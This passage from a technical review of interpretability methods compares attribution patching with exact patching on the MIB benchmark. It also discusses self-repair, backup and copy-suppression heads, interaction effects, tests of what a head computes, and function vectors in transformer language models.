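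where $x_v$ is the input to $v$. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. It moves the whole input at once, so all the edges share the same passes and it avoids the cost of doing integrated gradients head by head. *CircuitKIT* recommends it as the default.

The savings come with some loss of quality. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits with equal numbers of edges in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to perform comparably. ACDC tests each edge by removing it from the circuit that remains at that point, whereas EAP-IG scores every edge separately and so misses dependencies between edges.

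### Results on the MIB benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, makes it possible to compare such methods on the same terms. Each method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The benchmark patches everything outside the circuit and computes

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference for the circuit $C$, the full model $N$ or an empty circuit. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The *circuit-model distance*, or CMD, is the area between this curve and 1 across the nine sizes, so lower is better. The *circuit performance ratio*, or CPR, is the area under the curve, and it rewards circuits that outperform the model.

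The latest official results are those in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which scores methods on a private test set. A selection of the CMD scores:

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP, patching in averages | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
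| EAP, patching in altered prompts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges filtered out | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | Not run |

On IOI, the good methods now score nearly perfectly by this measure, so it is hard to distinguish them. It is less clear which method is best on the harder tasks. Integrated gradients help a great deal on IOI in Qwen-2.5, but plain EAP does better on both of the Llama tasks on the right. Filtering out edges whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of prompts gives the best or joint best score on IOI in all three models shown, but does very badly on multiple choice. An ensemble that averages three versions of EAP with a learned pruning method had the highest or joint highest CPR in all three settings where its creators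 entered it.

Exact patching of edges isn't clearly better either. Its CPR on IOI in GPT-2 is 2.30, against 1.85 for EAP-IG (inputs), but in Qwen-2.5 it scores lower on both IOI (1.21 against 1.63) and multiple choice (0.85 against 1.16). An exact score for each edge therefore doesn't guarantee a better circuit, presumably in part because exact patching also tests edges one at a time.

*Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which was not part of the official competition, supports the same conclusion. It presents a search method that accounts for interactions between components and tests it on twelve MIB combinations of model and task. Overall, the method's circuits were more faithful than those built from exact patches of one component at a time.

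### When an estimate is enough

Small models don't require estimates for individual heads, since an exact sweep takes little compute. In a large model, attribution patching works well for listing candidate heads, which is the use Nanda had in mind. False positives do little harm because the researcher can patch each candidate exactly and discard the false positives. Patching the top 150 heads of Llama-3.1-70B over 200 prompt pairs takes 30,000 runs, about 3% of a full sweep.

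False negatives are harder to deal with, because heads left off the list never get an exact test. Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random groups of the remaining components, which puts a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be. Patching a sample of low-scoring heads one by one also makes sense. Checking only the highest-scoring components reveals little about the rest. When Zhang, Zheng and Wang used the errors of the highest-scoring neurons to correct all the others, the result got worse in eight of nine settings.

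Estimates may also be enough for comparing large groups of heads across many models, as long as someone has checked them against exact patches in each kind of model. The 95% top-20 overlap that Pinier and colleagues found would justify using estimates for Llama-3.1-70B on their task, but the results from π0.5 are the reason not to assume that estimates are good enough elsewhere.

A claim about one named head needs an exact patch, especially if the claim is about the size or sign of the head's effect, or that the head has no effect. So does any conclusion that depends on the order of lower-ranked heads. Heads that work by redirecting the attention of later heads, as the S-Inhibition Heads do, need extra caution because a saturated softmax can hide nearly all of their effect.

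## Why can an important head look unimportant?

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but it can still make an important head look unimportant. When a researcher removes a head, later components recompute their outputs and may make up for most of the loss. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, removing all three Name Movers from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by only 5% for this reason. Gong, Lu and colleagues repeated the removal on their own IOI prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026). The logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight Backup Name Movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

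A single Name Mover can look even less important. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each head in both directions on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts. Restoring head 9.9 in the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head. Corrupting it in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it 12th among the heads. A researcher who used only noising would measure an effect about a ninth as large as with denoising.

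### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in a larger model. They ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", through a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They calculated how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced each layer's output in turn with its output on other prompts and measured how far that logit fell.

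The researchers expected that removing a layer would lower the top answer's logit by at least the layer's direct contribution, since the removal might also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more than usual, while the other attention layers barely changed. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. This compensation is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

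To see what this does to a patching result, suppose a head directly adds 4 to the logit difference and other components restore 70% of that, or 2.8. Removing the head then lowers the logit difference by only 1.2. Another head that adds 1.5 and has no backup would look more important. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define *self-repair* as the gap between the two measurements:

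$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE} = -1.2 - (-4) = 2.8$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect.

Researchers can't use the 70% figure as a constant to correct the scores. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads in later layers had some self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some there was almost none, while on others it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

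Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that the repair is usually incomplete. A circuit search mainly has to separate important heads from unimportant ones, and a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect. Borderline heads are more likely to be misclassified.

It isn't clear why models repair themselves, since nobody removes their heads in normal use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

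### Normalisation and erasure

Some of the repair doesn't come from any component doing more work. The number $\sigma$ by which layer normalisation divides the residual stream is proportional to the stream's length. A head that contributes strongly to the right answer often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. $\sigma$ then falls to a smaller value $\sigma'$, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else in the model changes, the logit changes by

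$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $\sigma/\sigma'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Without the 2% change in scale, it would have fallen by the full 0.5.

The type of ablation affects how often this happens. Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this as a rough indication because the percentages are unstable.

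Normalisation seems to matter less for the backup heads in IOI. When Gong and colleagues kept it fixed during ablation, the backup heads retained about 80% of the increase in their effect. Fixing normalisation is still a useful check because it separates changes in later components' outputs from changes in how the model scales those outputs.

MLP neurons are a second source of repair. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. A few neurons can account for much of it. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differ between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked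 among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of tokens, so there is no short list of repair neurons to switch off beforehand.

### Negative heads and copy suppression

Attention heads can also do this kind of erasure. In IOI, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the right name, which makes them look harmful. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general function. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because the word has just occurred. Head 10.7 detects that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the right answer, "war", get the highest logit. In IOI, the word the model is about to repeat is the right answer, so the same behaviour lowers the right answer's logit.

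Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights, which don't depend on any choice of prompts. McDougall and colleagues calculated which tokens the head would suppress if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten most suppressed. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of tokens the strongest match was the token itself. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's output, measured by KL divergence.

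Copy suppression leads to self-repair because the head has less to suppress when the Name Movers stop predicting "Mary". After McDougall and colleagues removed the Name Movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which respond in the opposite way but have the same effect on the answer:

| Type of head | When the Name Movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After removal of the Name Movers |
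|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends more to "Mary" | Lowers its logit | Lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends less to "Mary" | Raises its logit | Raises it more |

It is less clear what the backup heads detect. McDougall and colleagues removed from the backup heads' input only the part of the Name Movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", and most of the backup heads hardly responded. The signal they detect must therefore be mostly in the rest of the Name Movers' output, which doesn't directly favour "Mary".

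### Does ablation cause the repair or reveal it?

Terms such as "backup" and "self-repair" suggest that these components start working when something breaks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) argues that these components, which it calls *counterweights*, were already working against the removed component, and that ablation only releases this opposition. Copy suppression fits this description well, since head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" in every normal run. The paper claims that the description fits compensation in general.

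To test this, its experiments weaken a component gradually instead of removing it. The main task is to judge whether a statement is true or false, and each true statement has a matching false one. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons account for more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these *core* neurons to a range of values, described by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, the core has its normal value. At $\lambda = -1$, it has its value from the matching statement with the opposite answer. At $\lambda = 0$, it is halfway between the two, so it favours neither answer.

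At each dose, they measured how much another, later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict. A component that switches on after damage should stay flat at first and then rise. One that always opposes the core should change steadily:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution that doesn't depend on the core, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is about $-0.33 - 0.73\lambda$. The neuron lowers the score of the right verdict by 1.06 in the normal run, but by only 0.33 with the core halfway. Removing the core's signal therefore appears to do 0.73 less damage than it otherwise would, even though the neuron still lowers the right verdict's score.

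Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted results at two intermediate doses, explaining 65–91% of the variance depending on the model, but joining the neighbouring measurements predicted those results better. The data therefore support a gradual response, but not an exactly linear one.

The researchers then tested the claim on IOI by swapping the outputs of Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 between paired prompts. Of ten later heads, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next largest. The other negative head, 11.10, had a curved response that became straight once the researchers also controlled head 10.7. The exact count is less certain, because two of the heads no longer qualify if the fit leaves out the normal run.

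Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested several of the same heads in a different way, by comparing each head's effect with and without the Name Movers. Their results can be compared with the slopes:

| Backup head | Change in its effect once the Name Movers are removed | Slope $\gamma_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | +0.10 | −0.012 (may be zero) |
| 11.9 | +0.07 | −0.018 |
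| 10.10 | At most 0.02 either way | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | At most 0.02 either way | −0.004 (may be zero) |

The two columns come from different interventions, so only the order of the heads is comparable. Heads 11.2 and 10.2 respond most in both experiments. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers are present. Wang and colleagues noted that these two behave like Name Movers, and "weaker Name Movers" seems a better description of them than "backups".

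### Finding backups by removing the main heads first

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, uses removal as a search tool. The researcher chooses a primary set of heads, here the three Name Movers, and measures the effect of removing each other head twice, once with the primary set present and once with it removed. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{size}(\text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the primary set}) - \text{size}(\text{effect of removing } u \text{ with it})$$

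Gong and colleagues measure size by the variance of the changes in the logits, weighting each token by its normal probability, so the researcher doesn't have to specify a right answer. Subtracting the second term matters because a head that is equally important in both conditions isn't a backup. Scoring the 141 remaining heads of GPT-2 small takes 284 runs per prompt.

They checked whether the ranking put Wang and colleagues' eight backups near the top. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup outranks a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance:

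| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Best score using only the model without the Name Movers | 0.767 |
| Growth between the two conditions | 0.941 |

The result depends on removing the Name Movers in particular. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the Name Movers in depth and in the damage done by removing them. When they removed the 16 best matches instead, they recovered the backups with an average score of only 0.40.

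A high score could mean only that the method agrees with Wang and colleagues' labels, some of which look doubtful. A better test is whether the selected heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and held the eight highest-scoring heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads and 0.57 for the documented backups. The eight heads therefore appear to include some that help repair the behaviour but aren't on Wang and colleagues' list.

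The evidence beyond the Name Movers is weaker. Gong and colleagues removed other groups of heads from the IOI and repeated-token tasks and measured how much repair each remaining head did. The scores agreed with the measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to a circuit worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next-best induction heads in only five.

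The two papers disagree less about the facts than their terms suggest. Gong and colleagues call the backups "dormant", but in their data these heads contribute 0.57 before any ablation, and their contribution grows as more Name Movers are removed. Counterweights would behave the same way. The accounts would differ for a head that does nothing until most of the Name Movers' signal has gone. Gong and colleagues prove that such a head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in the intact model, but they don't show that GPT-2 small contains one. Under either account, researchers can detect the importance of these heads only when something else changes.

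### The amount of repair depends on the model

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, published in November, divide the repair among its sources. They remove the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI and account for the loss as

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and $H$ is the remaining fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads produced 0.97 of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

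They then compared six Pythia models by interpolating to the point where the removed heads had contributed exactly 0.5. In the smallest and largest models, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution removed ($D$) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repair from reduced copy suppression ($R$) | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| All other repair ($B + N$) | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Fall in the logit difference ($H$) | −0.05 | 0.38 |

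In the smaller model, removing the heads slightly improves the answer, so they would seem useless judging by an ablation score. In the larger model, heads with the same direct contribution look important. Comparing ablation scores between models of different sizes can therefore mislead researchers unless they also measure direct effects.

One reason for the difference is that copy suppression normally lowers the logit difference by about 25% of its final value in Pythia-410M but by only about 5% in Pythia-12B, so the larger model has less suppression to remove. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that smaller models overshoot in the middle layers and then correct for it, while larger ones form the answer more directly. They found the same trend in OPT, another family of models, but tested only IOI.

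An important head can also look unimportant when its weights are made less precise rather than ablated. Gupta and colleagues reduced the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately poor method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Why patching one head at a time misses interactions

Self-repair is one case of an *interaction*, in which one head's effect depends on the state of another. Suppose head A affects the output both directly and through a later head B. The table shows the logit difference in two imaginary models for each combination of head states, with the heads' outputs set by the researcher:

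| | B clean | B patched |
|---|---|---|
| **A clean** | 3 in both models | 1 in both models |
| **A patched** | 2 in the additive model, 1 in the interacting model | 0 in the additive model, 1 in the interacting model |

Patching B alone lowers the logit difference from 3 to 1 in both models. Patching A alone doesn't correspond to either cell in the bottom row, because B recomputes and its output lands somewhere between its clean and patched values. Suppose it lands halfway, and the logit difference is then 1 in both models. Patching one head at a time now gives the same results in both models.

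If A has already changed, patching B lowers the logit difference by another 2 in the additive model but has no effect in the interacting one. Someone who assumed that B's effect was always −2 would therefore be wrong about the interacting model. To find out which model is right, the researcher has to fill in the bottom row by patching A twice, once while holding B at its clean output and once while patching B as well.

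Kadu and colleagues call the formula they applied to the Name Movers the *four-point transport contrast*. It adds the top-left and bottom-right cells and subtracts the other two, which gives 3 + 0 − 1 − 2 = 0 in the additive model and 3 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 2 in the interacting one. The contrast measures how much B's effect changes when A changes, and "transport" refers to whether B's effect carries over.

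In real models, single-head patches don't land exactly on the points where an interaction is invisible, so the results are less clear-cut than in the example. Kadu and colleagues measured how much this helps in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, using the outputs of two attention layers rather than single heads. From the way the second output responded to the first, they worked out an interaction that patching one layer at a time should barely detect. In 171 runs, it was more than ten times as visible, in mean square, when they patched both layers as when they patched one at a time. The comparison is between what the two designs could detect, and it doesn't show that the models contain such an interaction.

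The problem grows with the number of components. If the connections between the components are linear and the researcher considers all formulas up to cubic, patching one component at a time leaves 30% of the possibilities untested with two components and 71% with five.

In IOI, the contrast on the connection from S-Inhibition Heads to Name Movers was typically only 2.62% of the Name Mover's usual effect. Kadu and colleagues set their criteria in advance and repeated that test on 24 new prompts from eight templates. In all eight templates, the typical contrast was below 1% of the full range of the Name Mover's effect, which is a looser standard than 1% of its usual effect. A comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive because most of those contrasts were too small to distinguish from rounding error.

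This is reassuring about how the two heads' outputs combine in the logits, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much larger interactions when they let later heads recompute. For example, corrupting negative head 10.7 in the clean run normally raises the logit difference by 1.25, but raised it by only 0.62 after they had corrupted S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to the single-head results and used it to fill in the missing cells. Its predictions of the contrast were off by 7.45 in the median run, while predicting zero was off by 0.010. Measuring the missing cells directly takes little computation, since each combination of replacement outputs requires only two additional runs.

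### Testing whole sets of heads

Single-head scores can be a poor guide to the effect of removing many heads together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while corrupting only the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact but reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is corrupted, so no single score for these heads could describe both cases.

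Testing every combination isn't possible, since 26 heads alone have 67 million subsets. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, build up a set gradually and score it as a whole. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of symbols, with either 50 B's and 150 C's or the reverse, and measured how this changed its preference between two arbitrary words. The difference between the two conditions, $\Delta$, is the effect they want to explain. A set of heads gets two scores:

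$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}$$

$\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the effect that remains after setting the heads' outputs to zero. $\Gamma$ is how far the preference moves after patching in the heads' average outputs from the other condition. Recovery is calculated in both directions and then averaged. A perfect set of heads scores 1 on both measures, and a patch that moves the preference too far scores lower.

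The two scores rule out different mistakes. A set of heads could score well on removal because deleting it damages the model in some general way, but patching it would then be unlikely to move the preference by the right amount. A set could also score well on recovery while other heads carry the same information, but removing it would then leave much of the effect in place.

At each step, Li and colleagues add the head that most improves the average of the two scores for the whole set. They compared the resulting sets with sets of equal size made by ranking heads on how well each one recovered the effect alone:

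| Order of symbols | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Sum | Sum when heads are ranked singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 | 1.880 | 1.865 |
| All C's first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 | 1.414 | 1.285 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 | 1.830 | 1.695 |
| Random | About 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 | 1.689 | 1.520 |

Scoring whole sets makes almost no difference when one head is enough and improves the total by 8–11% in the other cases, a modest gain for a much longer search. Both ways of choosing heads did far better than random selection, which removed only 2–7% of the effect. The selected heads also mattered in ordinary English. Li and colleagues chose eight heads using only symbolic prompts with yes-or-no answers, then removed them on an English task that asks whether more reports support one claim than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when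 random sets were removed.

To save computation, their search first ranks all 384 heads by their direct contributions and then keeps only the 48 that do best when tested individually. A backup head that does little in the intact model could therefore be discarded before the joint search begins. Repeating the first stage after removing the selected set, as Gong and colleagues do, would give the search another chance to find such heads.

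## Does a patching effect show what a head computes?

A patching effect, even one corrected for backup heads, shows that an answer depends on a head's output, but not what that output contributes. Suppose a model correctly answers "What time is it 2 hours after 3:00?" but fails once a researcher removes a certain head. That head might carry the choice to add instead of subtract, carry the number 2, indicate that the answer is a clock time, or raise the score of any plausible answer. Removing a head with any of these roles would cause a similar drop in performance, so the claim that this head selects addition needs evidence beyond the patching effect.

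### Four tests of a head's role

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four tests that researchers often run together:

- *Necessity:* does removing the head damage the behaviour?
- *Decodability:* can a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, read the task from the head's output?
- *Repair:* after an ablation, does restoring the head's own output on the same prompt undo the damage?
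- *Transfer:* if the head's output comes from a prompt that asks for a different computation, does the model perform that computation instead?

A head that carries the choice of operation into the rest of the model should pass all four tests. Quirke looked for such heads in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using five families of simple problems: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Each family includes opposite operations, such as adding and subtracting, or finding the largest and finding the smallest number.

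To test necessity, Quirke set one head's output to zero at every position and measured how far the log probability of the right answer fell. The head's score was this fall minus the largest fall on any other family. Quirke then took the five highest-scoring heads for each model and family, which gave 18 sets of heads with factual questions included as a sixth family. Thirteen sets were clearly selective, two did broader damage and three failed.

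Probes on these heads identified the family with 76–93% accuracy. The family is less specific than the role under test, and the model may not use this information. In Mistral, a probe on the five comparison heads identified the family 91.3% of the time. But Quirke still counts head 8.1, the highest-ranked of the five, as decodable, even though a probe on it identified the comparison requested in the prompt only 4.0% of the time.

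The repair test mainly shows where a head's output is needed. Restoring the output at every position would undo the ablation, so Quirke restored it at either the prompt positions or the answer positions. For head 23.12, the main arithmetic head in Qwen, restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of the damage, while restoring it at the prompt positions repaired only 2%. The head therefore seems to support the answer rather than select the operation. That support isn't specific to arithmetic. In a larger check, ablation lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and 10.0 points on other problems, mostly clock times.

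For transfer, the two prompts share a template, the candidate answers and the answer format, but ask for opposite operations. Quirke compared this patch with four controls:

| Control | Where the patched activation comes from | What a similar effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | A different prompt that asks for the target's operation | The patch carries general context |
| Same answer | A prompt with another operation but the target's answer | The patch carries the answer, or general context |
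| Same prompt | The target prompt itself | The patching procedure is faulty |
| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any disturbance of that size would do |

Quirke also required the patch to change which answer ranked first, since a small change in a score may not affect what the model outputs.

### A head that passes three tests and fails the fourth

The clock-time heads in Qwen looked like good candidates. Removing all five lowered the natural log of the right answer's probability by 1.875, which divides the probability by about 6.5. The largest fall on any other family was 0.486. Restoring the output of the leading head, head 0.0, at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, and restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%. So the model depends on this head while it processes the question, which is when it would have to choose between adding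 and subtracting.

Quirke then patched the head's output from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. In the example above, this would mean patching from "What time is it 2 hours after 3:00?" (5:00) into "What time is it 2 hours before 3:00?" (1:00). The patch raised the log probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, making that answer more than three times as likely.

The controls suggest that this effect is not a transfer of addition, although it would look like one without them. When source and target used the same operation, the log probability of the source's answer rose by 1.338, so the patch favours that answer at least as strongly as when the operations differ. The scores of answers in the wrong format moved along with this log probability. Quirke concludes that the patch moves broad prompt context. This is plausible because the head is in the first layer,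 where it works directly on token vectors before any other layer has combined them.

Seven other heads or sets of heads passed the first three tests by Quirke's criteria, but none passed the fourth. Either the patch changed the source answer's log probability by between −0.21 and +0.001, or the controls had comparable effects.

Quirke found a similar gap outside attention heads. On problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$, a probe could easily tell from Qwen's residual stream whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. But adding the direction that separates the two operations never produced the other operation's answer in 32 trials each way. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is 10.9% for each set of trials, although in one set the intervention barely affected the model.

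### What the failed transfers leave open

Quirke doesn't conclude that these models contain no portable representation of the operation. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 model-family combinations. The main results for heads lack complete confidence intervals, and each family had just 25 hand-written prompts.

The test might also fail to detect such a representation even if one existed. Quirke checked this by taking a vector already known to carry a task and adding it to Qwen's residual stream. Success on comparison problems rose from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. The transfer tests resemble the second case, since the target prompt already specifies an operation.

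Quirke also trained three small transformers to add and subtract. In one, a patch to the residual stream overrode the instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two never formed a compact representation that could be patched, so they don't help settle the question. None of these checks involved patching an individual head.

One head may be too small a unit to carry an operation. Patching all four S-Inhibition Heads together reversed GPT-2 small's preference on IOI, and patching the queries of eight binding heads usually made Qwen3-VL-8B answer the source prompt's question. Groups of heads can therefore carry a request into a prompt that asks for something else. Quirke also tested some sets of five heads, but selected them for the damage their removal caused, and that method doesn't necessarily identify heads that carry the operation together.

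### Function vectors

Transfer was more successful in a study of *in-context learning*, where a model infers a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", the model should continue with "slow". Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*.

For each task $t$, they averaged the output of each head $h$ at the last token over many prompts, which gives $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$. They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. Finally, they patched the average output into a run on a shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$ and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

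$$\text{CIE}_h = P\big(y \mid \tilde{p},\; a_h := \bar{a}_h^{\,t}\big) - P\big(y \mid \tilde{p}\big)$$

This is the head's *causal indirect effect* on one prompt. Its *average indirect effect* (AIE) is the mean over all prompts and tasks. Averaging over tasks gives higher scores to heads that carry information about whichever task is present than to heads that help with only one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) averages the same kind of score over 37 tasks and treats the high-scoring heads as a different mechanism from induction heads.

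Todd and colleagues kept the heads with the highest AIE, which were 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The sum of their average outputs is the *function vector* for the task:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of selected heads. To test the vector, they added it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the model. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

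| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Later work questions how independent function vectors are of the examples' format.

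The heads appear to carry information about which task to do, which later layers use to do it. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, presumably because too few layers remain to act on it. The vector also does more than favour likely answers. Todd and colleagues built substitute vectors that favoured the same top 100 tokens in the same proportions, but on antonyms the substitute reached 4.8% accuracy, against 48.2% for the real vector. On capital cities it reached 58.1%, against 83.2%, so favouring the names of capitals may account for much of the effect there.

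This evidence is about the sum of the heads' outputs and doesn't establish each head's role. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the method to models that process images. In its experiments, accuracy peaks with 6 to 12 heads and then declines as lower-ranked heads add noise. The ranking is therefore informative, but the selected heads could still include a weak one.

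A working function vector also does not prove that patching found the only suitable heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) select heads without patching, choosing those whose output differs most from what the head's average attention would predict. Function vectors built from these heads transfer about as well as those built with patching, and selecting the heads takes a single forward pass.

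### The subspace illusion

A head's output can carry several kinds of information at once, so a researcher may want to patch only part of it. One way is to patch along a single direction $v$ and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $a_A$ is the activation in the source run, $a_B$ the one in the destination run, and $v$ has length 1, the patched activation is

$$a_B + \big[(a_A - a_B)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

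*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find a $v$ for which this patch produces the desired answer.

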